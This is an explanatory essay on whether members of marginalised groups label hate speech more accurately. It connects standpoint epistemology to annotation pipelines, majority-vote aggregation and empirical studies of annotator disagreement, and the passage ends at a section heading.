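# Standpoint epistemology and hate speech annotation: do marginalised annotators see what others miss?

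## What is the advantage thesis, and how is hate speech labelled?

Standpoint epistemology is a family of theories about how people's place in society affects what they can know. Feminist philosophers and sociologists developed most of it from the 1970s onwards. Its best-known claim is that people in marginalised positions can know some things about oppression better than people in dominant ones. Philosophers have several names for this claim, including the "advantage thesis".

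Hate speech annotation means labelling posts, for instance as hateful or harmless. Companies and researchers need thousands of posts labelled by people to build software that finds abusive ones. The people who label them, called annotators, often disagree. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) connect annotation with standpoint epistemology. They argue that some disagreements among annotators come from differences in experience and knowledge, so a dataset builder who discards the minority's labels may be discarding those of the people who know most.

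### Where the idea comes from

Histories of the theory usually start with Hegel, who thought that the slave's position gives a better understanding of slavery than the master's. Marx and Engels applied this idea to class. The Hungarian Marxist Lukács went further in *History & Class Consciousness*, arguing that when the working class understands itself, it understands society as it objectively is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* lists the Marxist reasons for this view, including workers' central place in production and their interest in finding out whom capitalism serves. Workers could gain this understanding only by becoming collectively conscious of their role in the system, and feminist versions of the theory kept this condition.

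In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended the argument from workers to women. She reasoned that because women raise children and care for bodies, they are better placed than men to see whose needs a male-dominated society fails to meet. She wrote of a "feminist" standpoint, while the sociologist Dorothy Smith wrote of a "women's" one. The difference mattered because, for Hartsock, the standpoint comes from political struggle rather than from being a woman.

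*Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) gave the example that later writers use most. In 1940 almost 60 percent of employed Black women in the United States were domestic workers. They cooked, cleaned and raised children in white households, where they could see that their employers owed their position more to racism than to talent, but they could never belong to the family. Collins calls this position the "outsider within" and thinks Black women in university sociology are in a similar one. She adds a qualification that is relevant to annotation: the outlines of a Black women's standpoint may not be clear to Black women themselves, and one task of Black women intellectuals is to clarify them.

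Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, used the theory to advise researchers to start from marginalised lives. In her account, researchers draw their questions from those lives but may find the answers elsewhere, for instance in the conduct of policymakers. She takes an example from Smith, in which the better women care for bodies and houses, the less men see it as work, so a scholar who starts from men's lives will not think to ask who does it and why. Harding holds that anyone, including men, can start from women's lives.

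Later philosophers divided these ideas into three claims. The *situated knowledge thesis* is that social position shapes what people experience and the concepts and habits of attention they use to make sense of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* borrows Terri Elliot's example of a building where one person sees the entrance and a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. The *achievement thesis* is that a standpoint is a critical understanding of how power shapes a group's life, which people reach through collective reflection and struggle. The usual method is consciousness-raising, in which members of a group compare experiences and look for the pattern behind them. The third claim is the *advantage thesis* itself. In Fazelpour and Fleisher's example, a Black woman who has reached such a standpoint may notice that the seemingly flattering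 phrase "Strong Black Woman" can work as a harmful stereotype.

These claims are more modest than critics have sometimes supposed. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, reports that all sides of the debate agree that a viable standpoint theory cannot assume that a group's members share a fixed nature or that they automatically have better knowledge. The advantage is also local and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who claims one has to specify its subject matter and the people over whom it is an advantage. A gay annotator's advantage, if there is one, would concern posts about gay people and would not necessarily extend to posts about disabled people.

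### Two versions under one name

The advantage thesis has two versions, with different implications for hiring annotators. In the location version, the advantage comes from a person's social location, such as being Black, gay or a woman, which they have without doing anything. In the standpoint version, it comes from a standpoint, which a person has to achieve. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, distinguishes the two with a workplace example. A woman may notice sexism because it keeps happening to her, but she also needs a standpoint to understand how it affects her treatment at work or whether colleagues believe her.

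Toole concludes that only marginalised people can have the benefits of a marginalised location, though being marginalised does not guarantee them. People from dominant groups can also gain the benefits of a standpoint, because they can reach it through consciousness-raising. Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that outsiders can reach the standpoint, but only if they take part in the inquiry with members of the group.

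Unfortunately the vocabulary is a mess. Toole keeps "epistemic advantage" for locations and "epistemic privilege" for standpoints, and Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, follows her. Others do not:

| | Benefit of a social location | Benefit of an achieved standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Toole, Milanovich | "advantage" | "privilege" |
| Wylie | "advantage" | "advantage" |
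| Fazelpour and Fleisher | no separate name | "advantage" |

Another label, the "inversion thesis", is ambiguous because Toole uses it for the claim about locations and Milanovich uses it for the claim about standpoints. A reader who sees the sentence "marginalised people have an epistemic advantage" therefore has to check which claim the author means.

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, whose view Milanovich reports and opposes, would drop the achievement thesis because he worries that it lets academics decide in advance what marginalised people are supposed to think. He defines a group's standpoint as whatever view would win a majority vote among the marginalised people affected by the matter. A good poll of gay readers would therefore reveal the gay standpoint on a post to be annotated. On the classic definition, the poll would reveal only what people in that social position think, and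 some of them might not have reached a standpoint.

### What datasets mean by hate

The United Nations' *Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech* (2019) defines hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language with reference to a person" or group because of who they are. It lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender. Sexual orientation is not listed but falls under "other identity factor".

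Dataset builders mostly write their own definitions of hate speech. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, recommends a checklist by Urja Khurana and colleagues with five entries: the target groups, their social status, who is speaking, the kind of negative reference, and the possible consequence. Each entry changes what counts as hate speech. For example, a builder who considers social status may leave out insults against dominant groups. One who ignores the speaker cannot tell a reclaimed slur, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt, from the same word used by an outsider.

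Hate speech overlaps with *offensive* language and *toxicity*, but the three are not the same. Offensive language usually means rude or vulgar language, whether or not it is aimed at a group. Toxicity is the term used by Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments. Google defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Two friends swearing at each other over a football match are being offensive, and perhaps toxic, but not hateful. A polite statement that followers of a certain religion should not be allowed to vote is hateful, though it might pass as civil. Researchers have not kept the terms apart. In a comparison that Bhandari cites, Paula Fortuna and colleagues found that datasets used different definitions for similar concepts, so many of the datasets cannot be combined.

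### One post through the pipeline

Suppose a local newspaper shares a photograph of two men at their wedding, and a reader comments, "Lovely couple. Just keep them away from the school." Someone who knows the old accusation that gay men are a danger to children may recognise it at once, while someone who doesn't may see a clumsy joke. The comment is invented, but the labelling steps described below are the usual ones, and a judgement about the comment can be lost at any of them.

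**Sampling.** Researchers first collect posts through social media platforms' interfaces, which mostly work by keyword. A keyword search will miss the wedding comment, which contains neither a slur nor the word "gay", but it will pick up a gay man greeting his friends with a reclaimed slur. If the comment is collected, it may arrive without the photograph, and then "them" could be anybody. Bhandari names missing context as one of the three main challenges in the field.

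**Guidelines.** Next, the builders tell annotators what to look for. Bhandari sketches a definition for a dataset on hate against sexual minorities, under which a text must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur, and must also insult the group or incite violence, hate or discrimination. An annotator who reads that literally may well mark the wedding comment harmless, since it implies its stereotype without stating it. Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* guidelines, under which annotators apply the builders' rule, from *descriptive* ones, under which they give their own opinion. In Bhandari's table of 22 public datasets, 18 lean towards the prescriptive. In those datasets, an annotator's recognition of the accusation counts only if the rule allows for it. Annotators who must choose between "hateful" and "not hateful" also can't answer "depends who wrote it".

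Fourteen of those 22 datasets relied on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, or on other non-experts. Bhandari's table sorts annotators by expertise but has no column for whether they belonged to the group under attack. Annotators will not record the accusation if none of them knows it. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that hiring more people from the group will not fix this if they have had no opportunity to develop the relevant standpoint.

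**Labelling.** Several annotators then label each post, typically alone. Suppose four of five mark the wedding comment harmless and one marks it hateful. The form collects labels but not reasons, so the fifth annotator doesn't get to explain what the remark alludes to, the one fact that might have changed the others' minds.

**Aggregation.** The builders then combine the five labels into one. Twelve of the 22 datasets used a majority vote, so four "harmless" labels and one "hateful" label make the comment's gold label, the one treated as correct from then on, "harmless". Other methods preserve some of the disagreement. Perspective's developers, for instance, train it on the share of annotators who found a text toxic. By that method, one hateful label out of five would give 0.2. Where builders publish only the gold label, later users cannot tell a 4–1 split from a unanimous verdict.

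Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the gold labels. From this example the model learns that such phrasing is harmless, and it will treat similar posts that no annotator has read the same way. With a target of 0.2, the model still learns a weak signal of hate, but a platform that removes only posts scoring above, say, 0.7 will leave the comment up.

**Scoring.** Finally, developers test the model on posts held back from training, with gold labels produced in the same way. If the wedding comment is among them, a model that flags it loses a point. A model therefore scores higher the more often it agrees with the majority, and developers can't tell from the score whether the majority missed something.

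### Measuring agreement

Builders commonly publish a figure for how far their annotators agreed. Raw percentages flatter, because most posts in a typical sample are harmless and two people who tick "harmless" nearly every time will agree a great deal by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement one would expect if the same labels had fallen on the posts at random:

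alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. They both say "hateful" on 5 and "harmless" on 85, and they differ on 10. They agree on 90 percent of the posts, but alpha is only about 0.45 because it accounts for chance. Only 20 of their 200 labels are "hateful", so two labels drawn at random from the 200 would differ about 18 percent of the time. The annotators actually differ 10 percent of the time, which makes alpha 1 − 0.10/0.18. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the annotators disagree more than they would by chance. The measure also works with larger teams, with rating scales, and when some annotators skip some posts.

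Alpha measures consistency. Five annotators who have never heard the accusation about gay men and children could label the wedding comment, and a thousand like it, in perfect agreement. If a sixth joins them and keeps marking such comments as hateful, alpha falls by the same amount whether the sixth is careless, has a low threshold for calling anything hateful, or has recognised something the others missed. The same is true when only one annotator marks the reclaimed slur as harmless. Applied to annotation, the advantage thesis is a claim about which of these explanations is more likely when the dissenter belongs to the targeted group or has reached its standpoint.

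## Why might marginalised people recognise derogatory language better?

Toole uses a restaurant bill to explain what "knowing better" would mean. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out what each owes. One gets $43 and the other $45, and neither has any reason to trust her own answer over her friend's. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. But if one friend has drunk too much wine to add up properly, or has guessed without looking at the bill, the other is more likely to be right. Based on these cases, Toole defines a person as having an advantage on a question if she has more relevant evidence or handles the evidence more competently.

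People accept that weather forecasters and car mechanics meet this definition. Toole observes that they object only to the idea that marginalisation could put someone in the same position. Such an advantage makes a right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Stroh (2026), in *Insider-Outsider Members of Scientific Communities and Their Epistemic Advantages in Critical Reflection*, compares it to enrolling on a course that a famous philosopher teaches about her own new book. A student who skips the classes and never opens the book learns nothing from enrolling.

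### One phrase, five mechanisms

Standpoint theorists have proposed at least five ways marginalisation could give people more evidence or more competence. The phrase "strong Black woman", an example from Fazelpour and Fleisher, can illustrate all five. Suppose a hospital posts a story about a Black nurse who went back to double shifts a week after her mother's funeral, and a stranger comments, "She'll be fine. Strong Black woman!" The stereotype credits Black women with an unusual capacity to endure hardship, and people who believe it may offer these women less help. This invented comment would not count as hate speech under many dataset builders' definitions, but it is a good test of recognition because readers can see the harm only if they know something the comment leaves out.

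The simplest mechanism is experience. A Black woman may have heard "strong Black woman" from a manager who refused her leave, or from relatives who left her to look after a parent alone, so she knows what tends to follow it. She may also have heard it from friends who meant it warmly. Someone who has only seen the phrase on mugs and T-shirts has fewer cases to compare. The Black woman's experience gives her grounds for distinguishing a stranger's derogatory use of it from a friend's message saying "So proud of you, strong Black woman". The advantage thesis requires her to recognise both, because an annotator who objected to every use would catch the stranger's comment but also flag the friend's.

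Experience is of limited use without concepts to interpret it. Toole's example is *colorism*, prejudice against darker skin. A reader who has this concept may notice that light-skinned Black actresses get more roles and magazine covers than dark-skinned ones, while a reader without it may miss the pattern. Two other concepts fit the nurse comment. *Misogynoir* is the scholar Moya Bailey's word for the particular contempt that Black women face. A *microaggression* is a small everyday slight, often unintended, that reflects a prejudice. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, give the examples of telling a woman to smile and praising a Black person for being articulate. Both sound friendly, but a reader who knows the concept will not assume that a friendly comment is harmless. Having the concept is not always enough, though. Toole points out that someone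 can have the concept of sexual harassment and still mistake an instance of it for harmless flirting.

Through training or long experience, people also develop habits of noticing certain things, which the philosopher Quill Kukla calls "second natures". A reader who has often met the stereotype may first notice "She'll be fine", the part of the comment that dismisses the nurse's grief. *Standpoint Know-How*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, treats this kind of noticing as a skill, like recognising species of tree, and adds that skilled people can't always explain their judgements. An expert doctor may see that a tumour is benign without being able to say exactly why. Similarly, an annotator might be right about the nurse comment but struggle to give her reasons. This complicates Fazelpour and Fleisher's suggestion that builders collect reasons as well as labels, since some of the best annotators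 might give poor reasons. Habits of attention can also lead to mistakes, and a reader who has learned to expect insults may find one in a friendly remark.

Kukla argues in *Objectivity and Perspective in Empirical Knowledge* (2006) that a person's history can give her good reasons for an objective belief, even if others lack those reasons. Kukla treats reasons that everyone can share as an ideal for inquirers to work towards, and thinks a belief can be justified before they get there. This offers an answer to a sceptic who might doubt that there is any fact about whether a comment is demeaning if only some people can see that it is. *Standpoint Know-How* similarly points out that a certain bird is in fact a blue tit, even though recognising one takes practice.

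Marginalised people may also recognise derogatory language better because they have to see things from two sides. In 1903 the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois described the "double consciousness" of Black Americans, who saw themselves through their own eyes and through those of a society that looked down on them. Collins's "outsider within" is a later version of the idea. Toole attributes the difference to power, because people who are vulnerable to others have to anticipate how those others will see them, while the powerful can manage without doing the same. A Black woman can therefore read the nurse comment both as admiration, which its writer probably intended, and as a reason for leaving the nurse to cope alone.

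Stroh, writing about scientists from marginalised groups, argues that someone who holds two conflicting frameworks knows she does not have to accept all the assumptions of either. Where the frameworks clash, she has a reason to check both, and if one assumption turns out to be baseless, she has another to replace it. In the nurse's case, they clash over why Black women endure so much. The stranger assumes that Black women are naturally tough. A reader who has also considered that they may have had little choice is more likely to notice this assumption.

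The last mechanism is motive. If the nurse's manager believes the stereotype, the nurse may have to work another double shift, whereas a white man loses nothing by failing to notice it. Motive gives people a reason to gather evidence and practise recognising derogatory language, though it does not make anyone right by itself. It can also discourage recognition, because it may hurt to admit that a familiar compliment is demeaning.

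The table sorts these mechanisms by what they provide and by whether they come with a person's social location or have to be achieved.

| Mechanism | What it provides | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Evidence | Social location |
| Concepts | Evidence and competence | Consciousness-raising |
| Habits of attention | Competence | Social location |
| Seeing from both sides | Mainly evidence | Social location |
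| Motive | A reason to seek both | Social location |

Four of the five come with the location, which may seem to support the location version of the advantage thesis. Toole replies that people interpret their experiences through ideas they absorbed from society, and that those ideas often make oppression look natural. A woman who grew up hearing "strong Black woman" as praise might have plenty of relevant experience and still conclude, when she is exhausted, that she has failed to be strong. If she talks to other women and finds that they have all drawn the same conclusion, she may start to question the phrase instead of herself. On Toole's account, an annotator who belongs to the group but has never been through such a process may have the evidence and misread it.

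### What dominant groups fail to see

Marginalised annotators can also have an advantage because other annotators are worse at recognising derogatory language. The philosopher Charles Mills, in *White Ignorance* (2007), describes errors about race that white people share as a group and that serve their interests. He examines several causes, including selective memory of the past, the treatment of white people as the norm, and a readiness to dismiss what non-white people report. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the chapter, Mills includes moral misjudgements as well as factual mistakes. So an annotator could know the history behind the nurse comment and still misjudge how much it matters.

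The content of this ignorance changes over time. In *Global White Ignorance*, Mills writes that white people once justified their advantages by claiming to be a superior race that deserved them, while today they more often deny having any advantages or credit them to effort. People can express these newer beliefs without slurs. For example, a post might claim that Black people would have nothing to complain about if they worked harder, and an annotator who shares that belief may see it as an ordinary opinion about work.

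Mills did not think every white person is ignorant in this way, and he expected some to overcome it. Bain (2023), in *Mills's account of white ignorance*, reads the theory as explaining how social structures produce ignorance, which makes it a poor guide to any one person. McGoey (2024), in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, objects that Mills's concept still treats white people too much as a single group and obscures what very poor white people have in common with very poor people of colour. If she is right, "white annotator" may be too broad a category to predict much about how someone labels.

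Sometimes the concept people need does not exist yet. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University in the 1970s, where a senior academic repeatedly groped her. She left her job and applied for unemployment insurance. She had no name for what had driven her out, so she gave "personal reasons", and the insurance office turned her down. Women who took up her case planned a public meeting about such behaviour, and they came up with the term "sexual harassment" while working on the publicity. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the case to explain *hermeneutical injustice*, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts puts some people at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own experiences.

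At the start of this story, Wood had plenty of evidence but no better concepts than anyone else. The women gained a conceptual advantage only by talking to each other, which fits the standpoint version of the thesis. Even then, the rest of society did not have to adopt their term. According to Mills, excluding non-white people's concepts from accepted discussion helps keep white ignorance going. Annotation could go wrong at either stage. An annotator may feel that something about a post is nasty but have no word for it, or she may have the word but be working from guidelines whose writers have never heard of it.

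### Could outsiders have the same advantage?

The philosopher Lidal Dror distinguishes two claims about this advantage, which Larson (2026) quotes in *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* The "weak inversion thesis" is that marginalised people tend to be better placed to know how their own marginalisation works because they tend to have more relevant experience and more motivation. On this view the advantage is contingent, since other people could in principle acquire both. The "strong inversion thesis" is that marginalised people are better placed simply because of their social location.

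Dror tests the strong thesis by adapting Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the science of colour vision but has never seen red. Dror imagines Jane, a white activist who has learned practically everything about anti-Black oppression that a person can learn without being Black. Jane doesn't know what this oppression feels like, but Dror denies that this makes her much worse at understanding how racism operates. Dror argues that most claims about oppression are about how people treat each other, and their truth doesn't depend on how anyone feels. Dror therefore accepts the weak thesis and rejects the strong one, except for claims whose truth does depend on how oppressed people feel.

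Dror also thinks the answer matters morally, because if privileged people could know about oppression, they are often to blame for not knowing. Very few annotators are like Jane, so even a contingent advantage could make a large difference to their labels. Social location would then matter mostly as a rough sign of experience and motivation. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a 2024 post on a Cardiff University blog, allows that social location could serve as such a proxy when the real sources of the advantage are hard to observe.

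Walter and Mossner base their defence of the strong thesis on emotions. They begin with what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called "outlaw emotions", feelings that conflict with what a person believes she ought to feel. A woman who receives a sexist compliment may think she should be flattered and still feel uneasy. Her unease is a clue that something is wrong, and she can feel it before she has a concept for the problem. A Black woman might feel the same about the nurse comment. So far, this only adds a sixth mechanism, which Dror could accept.

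Walter and Mossner then argue that feeling can change what a person knows. They use an example from the philosopher Peter Goldie, in which someone judges from the temperature and thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous, then slips and hears the ice crack. Goldie holds that the person now thinks of the danger in a completely new way, rather than having the same thought with some fear added. They admit that the old thought was good enough to keep the person off the lake.

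Walter and Mossner also argue that concepts such as sexual harassment depend partly on how people experience an act. The same remark can be flirtation in one setting and harassment in another. An outsider could learn from women that groping and catcalling are harassment, but that list would not tell him whether it is harassment when a man tells a woman that she has a nice smile and should use it more. No checklist covers every case, because instances of harassment have no outward feature in common. They argue that women who have lived with harassment recognise the pattern as a whole, while outsiders can only add to their lists as new cases come up.

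Dror replies that once people describe their feelings, the feelings become evidence that everyone can use. Walter and Mossner answer that outsiders then depend on being told. Jane could in principle work out mathematicians' results for herself if they stopped sharing them, but she could not do the same for Black people's experiences.

Michael Hannon, another critic of the strong thesis, thinks it is false if it means that outsiders can know nothing of what marginalised people know, and trivial if it means that they cannot know all of it, since nobody fully grasps anyone else's perspective. Walter and Mossner reply that outsiders cannot acquire some of the knowledge marginalised people have about oppression, whereas anyone can learn a mathematician's theorems without fully sharing the mathematician's perspective.

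Julia Serano, a trans woman, has lived in both social locations, so her memoir comes close to a direct comparison. Before her transition, she knew that men harassed women but assumed they were crudely expressing sexual interest. She writes that she understood the hostility only when men began harassing her. Her account suggests that experience taught her something that general knowledge had not. However, it is one person's recollection, and it can't show that experience is the only way to learn this.

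The argument from emotions is weaker for hate speech annotation than for harassment, because many of the cues that Walter and Mossner describe, such as a charged silence or a forced smile, come from being in the room. An annotator usually has only text. The United Nations' definition of hate speech also does not mention how anyone feels, although Google's definition of toxicity does refer to a reaction, leaving the discussion. Knowing how gay readers react helps an annotator judge whether a comment would drive them away, but an outsider could learn this from a survey. The checklist argument also has a gap, because an outsider who has studied thousands of examples may have picked up a skill that no checklist captures, much as birdwatchers do.

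Walter and Mossner do not claim that marginalised people are infallible, and they expect people from different marginalised backgrounds to disagree at times about whether a remark is a microaggression. They think the dispute between the two theses makes little practical difference, because defenders of the weak thesis concede that most privileged people are unlikely to catch up. A dataset builder can therefore focus on how much the annotators she can hire already know, without settling what outsiders could know in principle.

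Vanello (2025) makes a more limited claim about experience in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*. He argues that people who have suffered a wrong can understand an aspect of it that others cannot, which is what it means to live as someone it happened to. He compares Holocaust survivors with historians of the Holocaust. The historians may know far more about its causes, but their testimony could not simply replace the survivors'. Vanello explicitly denies that this makes people who have been wronged better placed overall. If he is right, targeted annotators might contribute more to judging how bad a post is than to judging whether it meets a definition.

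### The argument applied to annotation

Fazelpour and Fleisher use standpoint theory to criticise the way builders settle disagreements between annotators. They call the problem "perspectival homogenization", which occurs when some part of the development process suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason. They make their argument in continuous prose. Set out in steps, with the unstated ones added, it runs roughly as follows:

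1. Recognising some hate speech takes knowledge of how the targeted group is oppressed. (Needs evidence.)
2. People who have reached the group's standpoint tend to have more of this knowledge than other people. (Needs evidence.)
3. Their knowledge affects their labels, so that on posts of this kind they disagree with other annotators and are right more often. (Needs evidence.)
4. They are usually a minority among the annotators of a post. (Needs evidence.)
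5. A majority vote discards the minority's labels. (True by definition.)
6. Therefore, on posts of this kind, majority voting tends to discard the labels of the people best placed to judge.

The mechanisms in this section support the second premise but do not settle the third, because strict guidelines can keep what annotators know out of their labels before anyone votes, as with the wedding comment. The fourth is difficult to check for many existing datasets because their builders did not report which annotators belonged to the targeted group, let alone which had reached a standpoint.

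Fazelpour and Fleisher cite evidence of harm. Some models disproportionately mislabel posts in African American English as toxic, and some fail to recognise homophobic content as hate speech. We would expect such failures if the argument were sound. But they could have other causes, such as unrepresentative samples of posts, so they do not show that labels from people with the relevant standpoint would have prevented them.

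The conclusion covers only posts that call for special knowledge, and an example with invented numbers shows why this restriction matters. Suppose five annotators judge hateful posts independently. One has the relevant standpoint and recognises 90 percent of the posts, whether the hate is coded or open. The other four each recognise 30 percent of posts that rely on a coded stereotype and 80 percent of posts that contain open abuse. A majority vote catches about 32 percent of the coded posts, far fewer than the one annotator would catch alone, and replacing the four with eight similar colleagues lowers this to about 18 percent. For open abuse, the majority of five catches about 96 percent, more than the annotator with the standpoint. Majority voting therefore works badly when most annotators tend to miss the same kind of post, even though it works well when most are more likely to be right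 than wrong.

The argument also does not imply that a lone dissenter is usually right. Fazelpour and Fleisher acknowledge that not every minority position is worth preserving.

### Reaching a similar conclusion without standpoint theory

A reader who doubts standpoint theory can still accept much of this argument. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that feminist empiricists, who explain differences in knowledge mainly by differences in evidence, can argue similarly. They also cite Liam Kofi Bright, who argues that, given how the world is, any empiricist should agree with standpoint theorists on many points. For annotation, an empiricist could replace the second premise with the plainer claim that people targeted by hate speech have usually seen more of it and know more about its context. More evidence generally leads to better judgements, so these people will tend to judge possible hate speech better.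 This version does not require consciousness-raising or knowledge that outsiders could never have.

Empiricists and standpoint theorists can also disagree about who recognises derogatory language best. A straight moderator who has spent ten years removing abuse from a gay forum may have more evidence about anti-gay language than a gay man who has rarely met any. The empiricist would expect the moderator to do better, at least on the kinds of abuse found there. A standpoint theorist would also ask whether the moderator had ever discussed what he saw with gay people, since he might have read thousands of posts and misunderstood many of them.

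Fazelpour and Fleisher give another reason to include targeted people, one that holds even if no annotator has an advantage over the others. People with different backgrounds tend to know different things and approach problems differently, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The benefit is greatest when a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on local knowledge, and may be small when the task is routine. Labelling a post that consists of a well-known slur and a threat is fairly routine, but labelling the nurse comment is not. Five annotators who have all met "strong Black woman" only as a compliment are likely to all mislabel it.

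## Do members of targeted groups label differently from other people?

If members of targeted groups recognise hateful or harmless speech better than other people, they should label at least some posts differently. Researchers have looked for such differences by comparing groups of annotators, mostly in the United States. A difference does not show which group is right, but if there were none, there would be nothing in annotation for the advantage thesis to explain.

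Nearly all of these comparisons sort annotators by social location, because researchers can ask about race or religion in a single question. They do not record whether an annotator has been through anything like consciousness-raising, so they test the location version of the thesis more directly than the standpoint version. A small gap between groups might only mean that few of the annotators had reached their group's standpoint.

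### Tweets about Black Americans

In *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language*, Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) had 291 crowdworkers and university students rate 5,188 tweets about Black Americans. The researchers selected the tweets using keywords, which included common hate terms but also the phrase "black girl magic". At least five raters scored each tweet's "racial sentiment" from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive).

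As Larimore and colleagues expected, white raters gave more positive scores, but only by 0.071 points on average, equivalent to a one-point difference on one tweet in 14. The researchers concluded that a gap of this size may not substantially affect annotation.

The average hid larger gaps on certain subjects. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the tweets' vocabulary into 12 topics, and for seven of them the gap between White and non-White raters depended on how prominent the topic was in a tweet. They gave three examples:

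| Tweet | Average score, White raters | Average score, non-White raters |
|---|---|---|
| News of a meeting held because police had briefly detained an African American man who was cleaning outside his home | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| A quotation from Martin Luther King about forgiveness, offered as an idea for Lent | 2 | 0 |
| A White person's complaint about being criticised by allies while trying to fight white supremacy | 0 | 2 |

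In the first example, White raters may have been thinking of the meeting, an attempt to put things right, and the other raters of the detention. In the third, the non-White raters were more positive. The researchers chose each example from the 20 tweets with the most disagreement among those where the topic was prominent, so these are extreme cases. None of the three tweets attacks Black people, so they show that the groups read tweets about race differently, but not that either group overlooks hate.

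The "non-White" group contained Black, Asian and Latino raters, and anyone who ticked more than one race. Larimore and colleagues pooled them because the sample was too small to analyse each group separately, so their figures cannot show how Black raters, the in-group for these tweets, differed from the rest. Suppose a third of the non-White raters were Black, and only they differed from White raters, by 0.21 points. The pooled gap would then be 0.07, about what the researchers found. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed language, criticises such comparisons for assuming that all people of colour experience hate in the same way.

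*Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) overstates this result, citing it as showing that White annotators were "far less competent" than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. Larimore and colleagues asked about sentiment, not racism, did not analyse Black raters separately, and had no correct answers against which to measure competence.

### Identity or beliefs?

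Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, compared Black and White annotators and asked about their beliefs. In the larger of their two studies, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearing but no insult to any group.

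Black and White annotators both found the anti-Black posts offensive, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The gap between women and men on the same posts was about as large, at 0.32. Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how *racist* they rated the posts.

Larimore and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2016 experiment by Amanda Williams and colleagues. White students were as likely as students of colour to find racially themed memes offensive, but rated them as less offensive. Both results fit the idea, based on Vanello's account, that targeted people may contribute most to judging how bad a post is.

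Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. Sap and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and people who scored higher found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). The gap between Black and White annotators would be only about 0.1 if expressed as a correlation. People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the posts as more offensive (0.45), and conservatives rated them as less offensive (−0.37).

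The link with racist beliefs is partly unsurprising, because one of the five posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and someone who agrees is unlikely to call the post racist. The correlation still matters for annotation, because a dataset builder who recruits by race alone will get annotators whose beliefs vary widely. It also gives some support to the standpoint version of the thesis, in which what people have come to understand matters more than their social location. However, a questionnaire about racial attitudes is a very rough measure of a standpoint, since a person can reject racist beliefs without having worked out an understanding of racism with others.

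White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected White annotators to see more offence. The five posts were mild, so there may have been little for anyone to misread. One joked about spending imaginary money on a home studio and the last three dollars on flowers. The smaller study used 173 annotators and 571 posts, and some of its posts in African American English also contained swearing or slurs. Race again made no significant difference to the ratings of posts in African American English, although only about 35 of the annotators were Black. Conservatives, however, rated these posts as more offensive and more racist, especially those containing a reclaimed slur.

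Traditionalism, meaning respect for established norms and elders, was the strongest predictor of how annotators rated posts that contained only swearing. Those who scored high on it found the swearing more offensive. So the same annotator could be lenient towards "I don't like black doctors" and strict about a complaint that mosquito bites "fucking hurt".

Sap and colleagues also tested whether Google's Perspective API, a comment-scoring service, matched some annotators better than others. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers called this test a pilot.

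In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) examined how annotators' views of a group relate to their labelling of posts about it. They asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, for warmth and competence. The participants then labelled 56 posts about those groups, on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Each extra point of perceived competence, on an eight-point scale, went with 3 percent more hate labels for posts about the group. Someone who gave a group the top score would assign about 23 percent more hate labels than someone who gave it the bottom one. Participants also disagreed with each other more over posts about groups they considered incompetent. Warmth had no significant effect.

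These researchers identified one way prejudice could lead annotators to miss hate, though they did not compare in-group with out-group annotators. People who think less of a group may be slower to see an attack on its dignity. A member of the group could hold the same stereotype, so this explanation is not limited to outsiders.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tests whether annotators' characteristics can explain why toxicity and hate speech labels split into opposing camps, and it also finds that opinions matter. Religiousness and opinions about toxicity were more strongly linked to these splits when the groups compared were further apart. For example, very religious and non-religious annotators were more clearly on different sides than groups closer together on the scale.

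### Where group membership matters little

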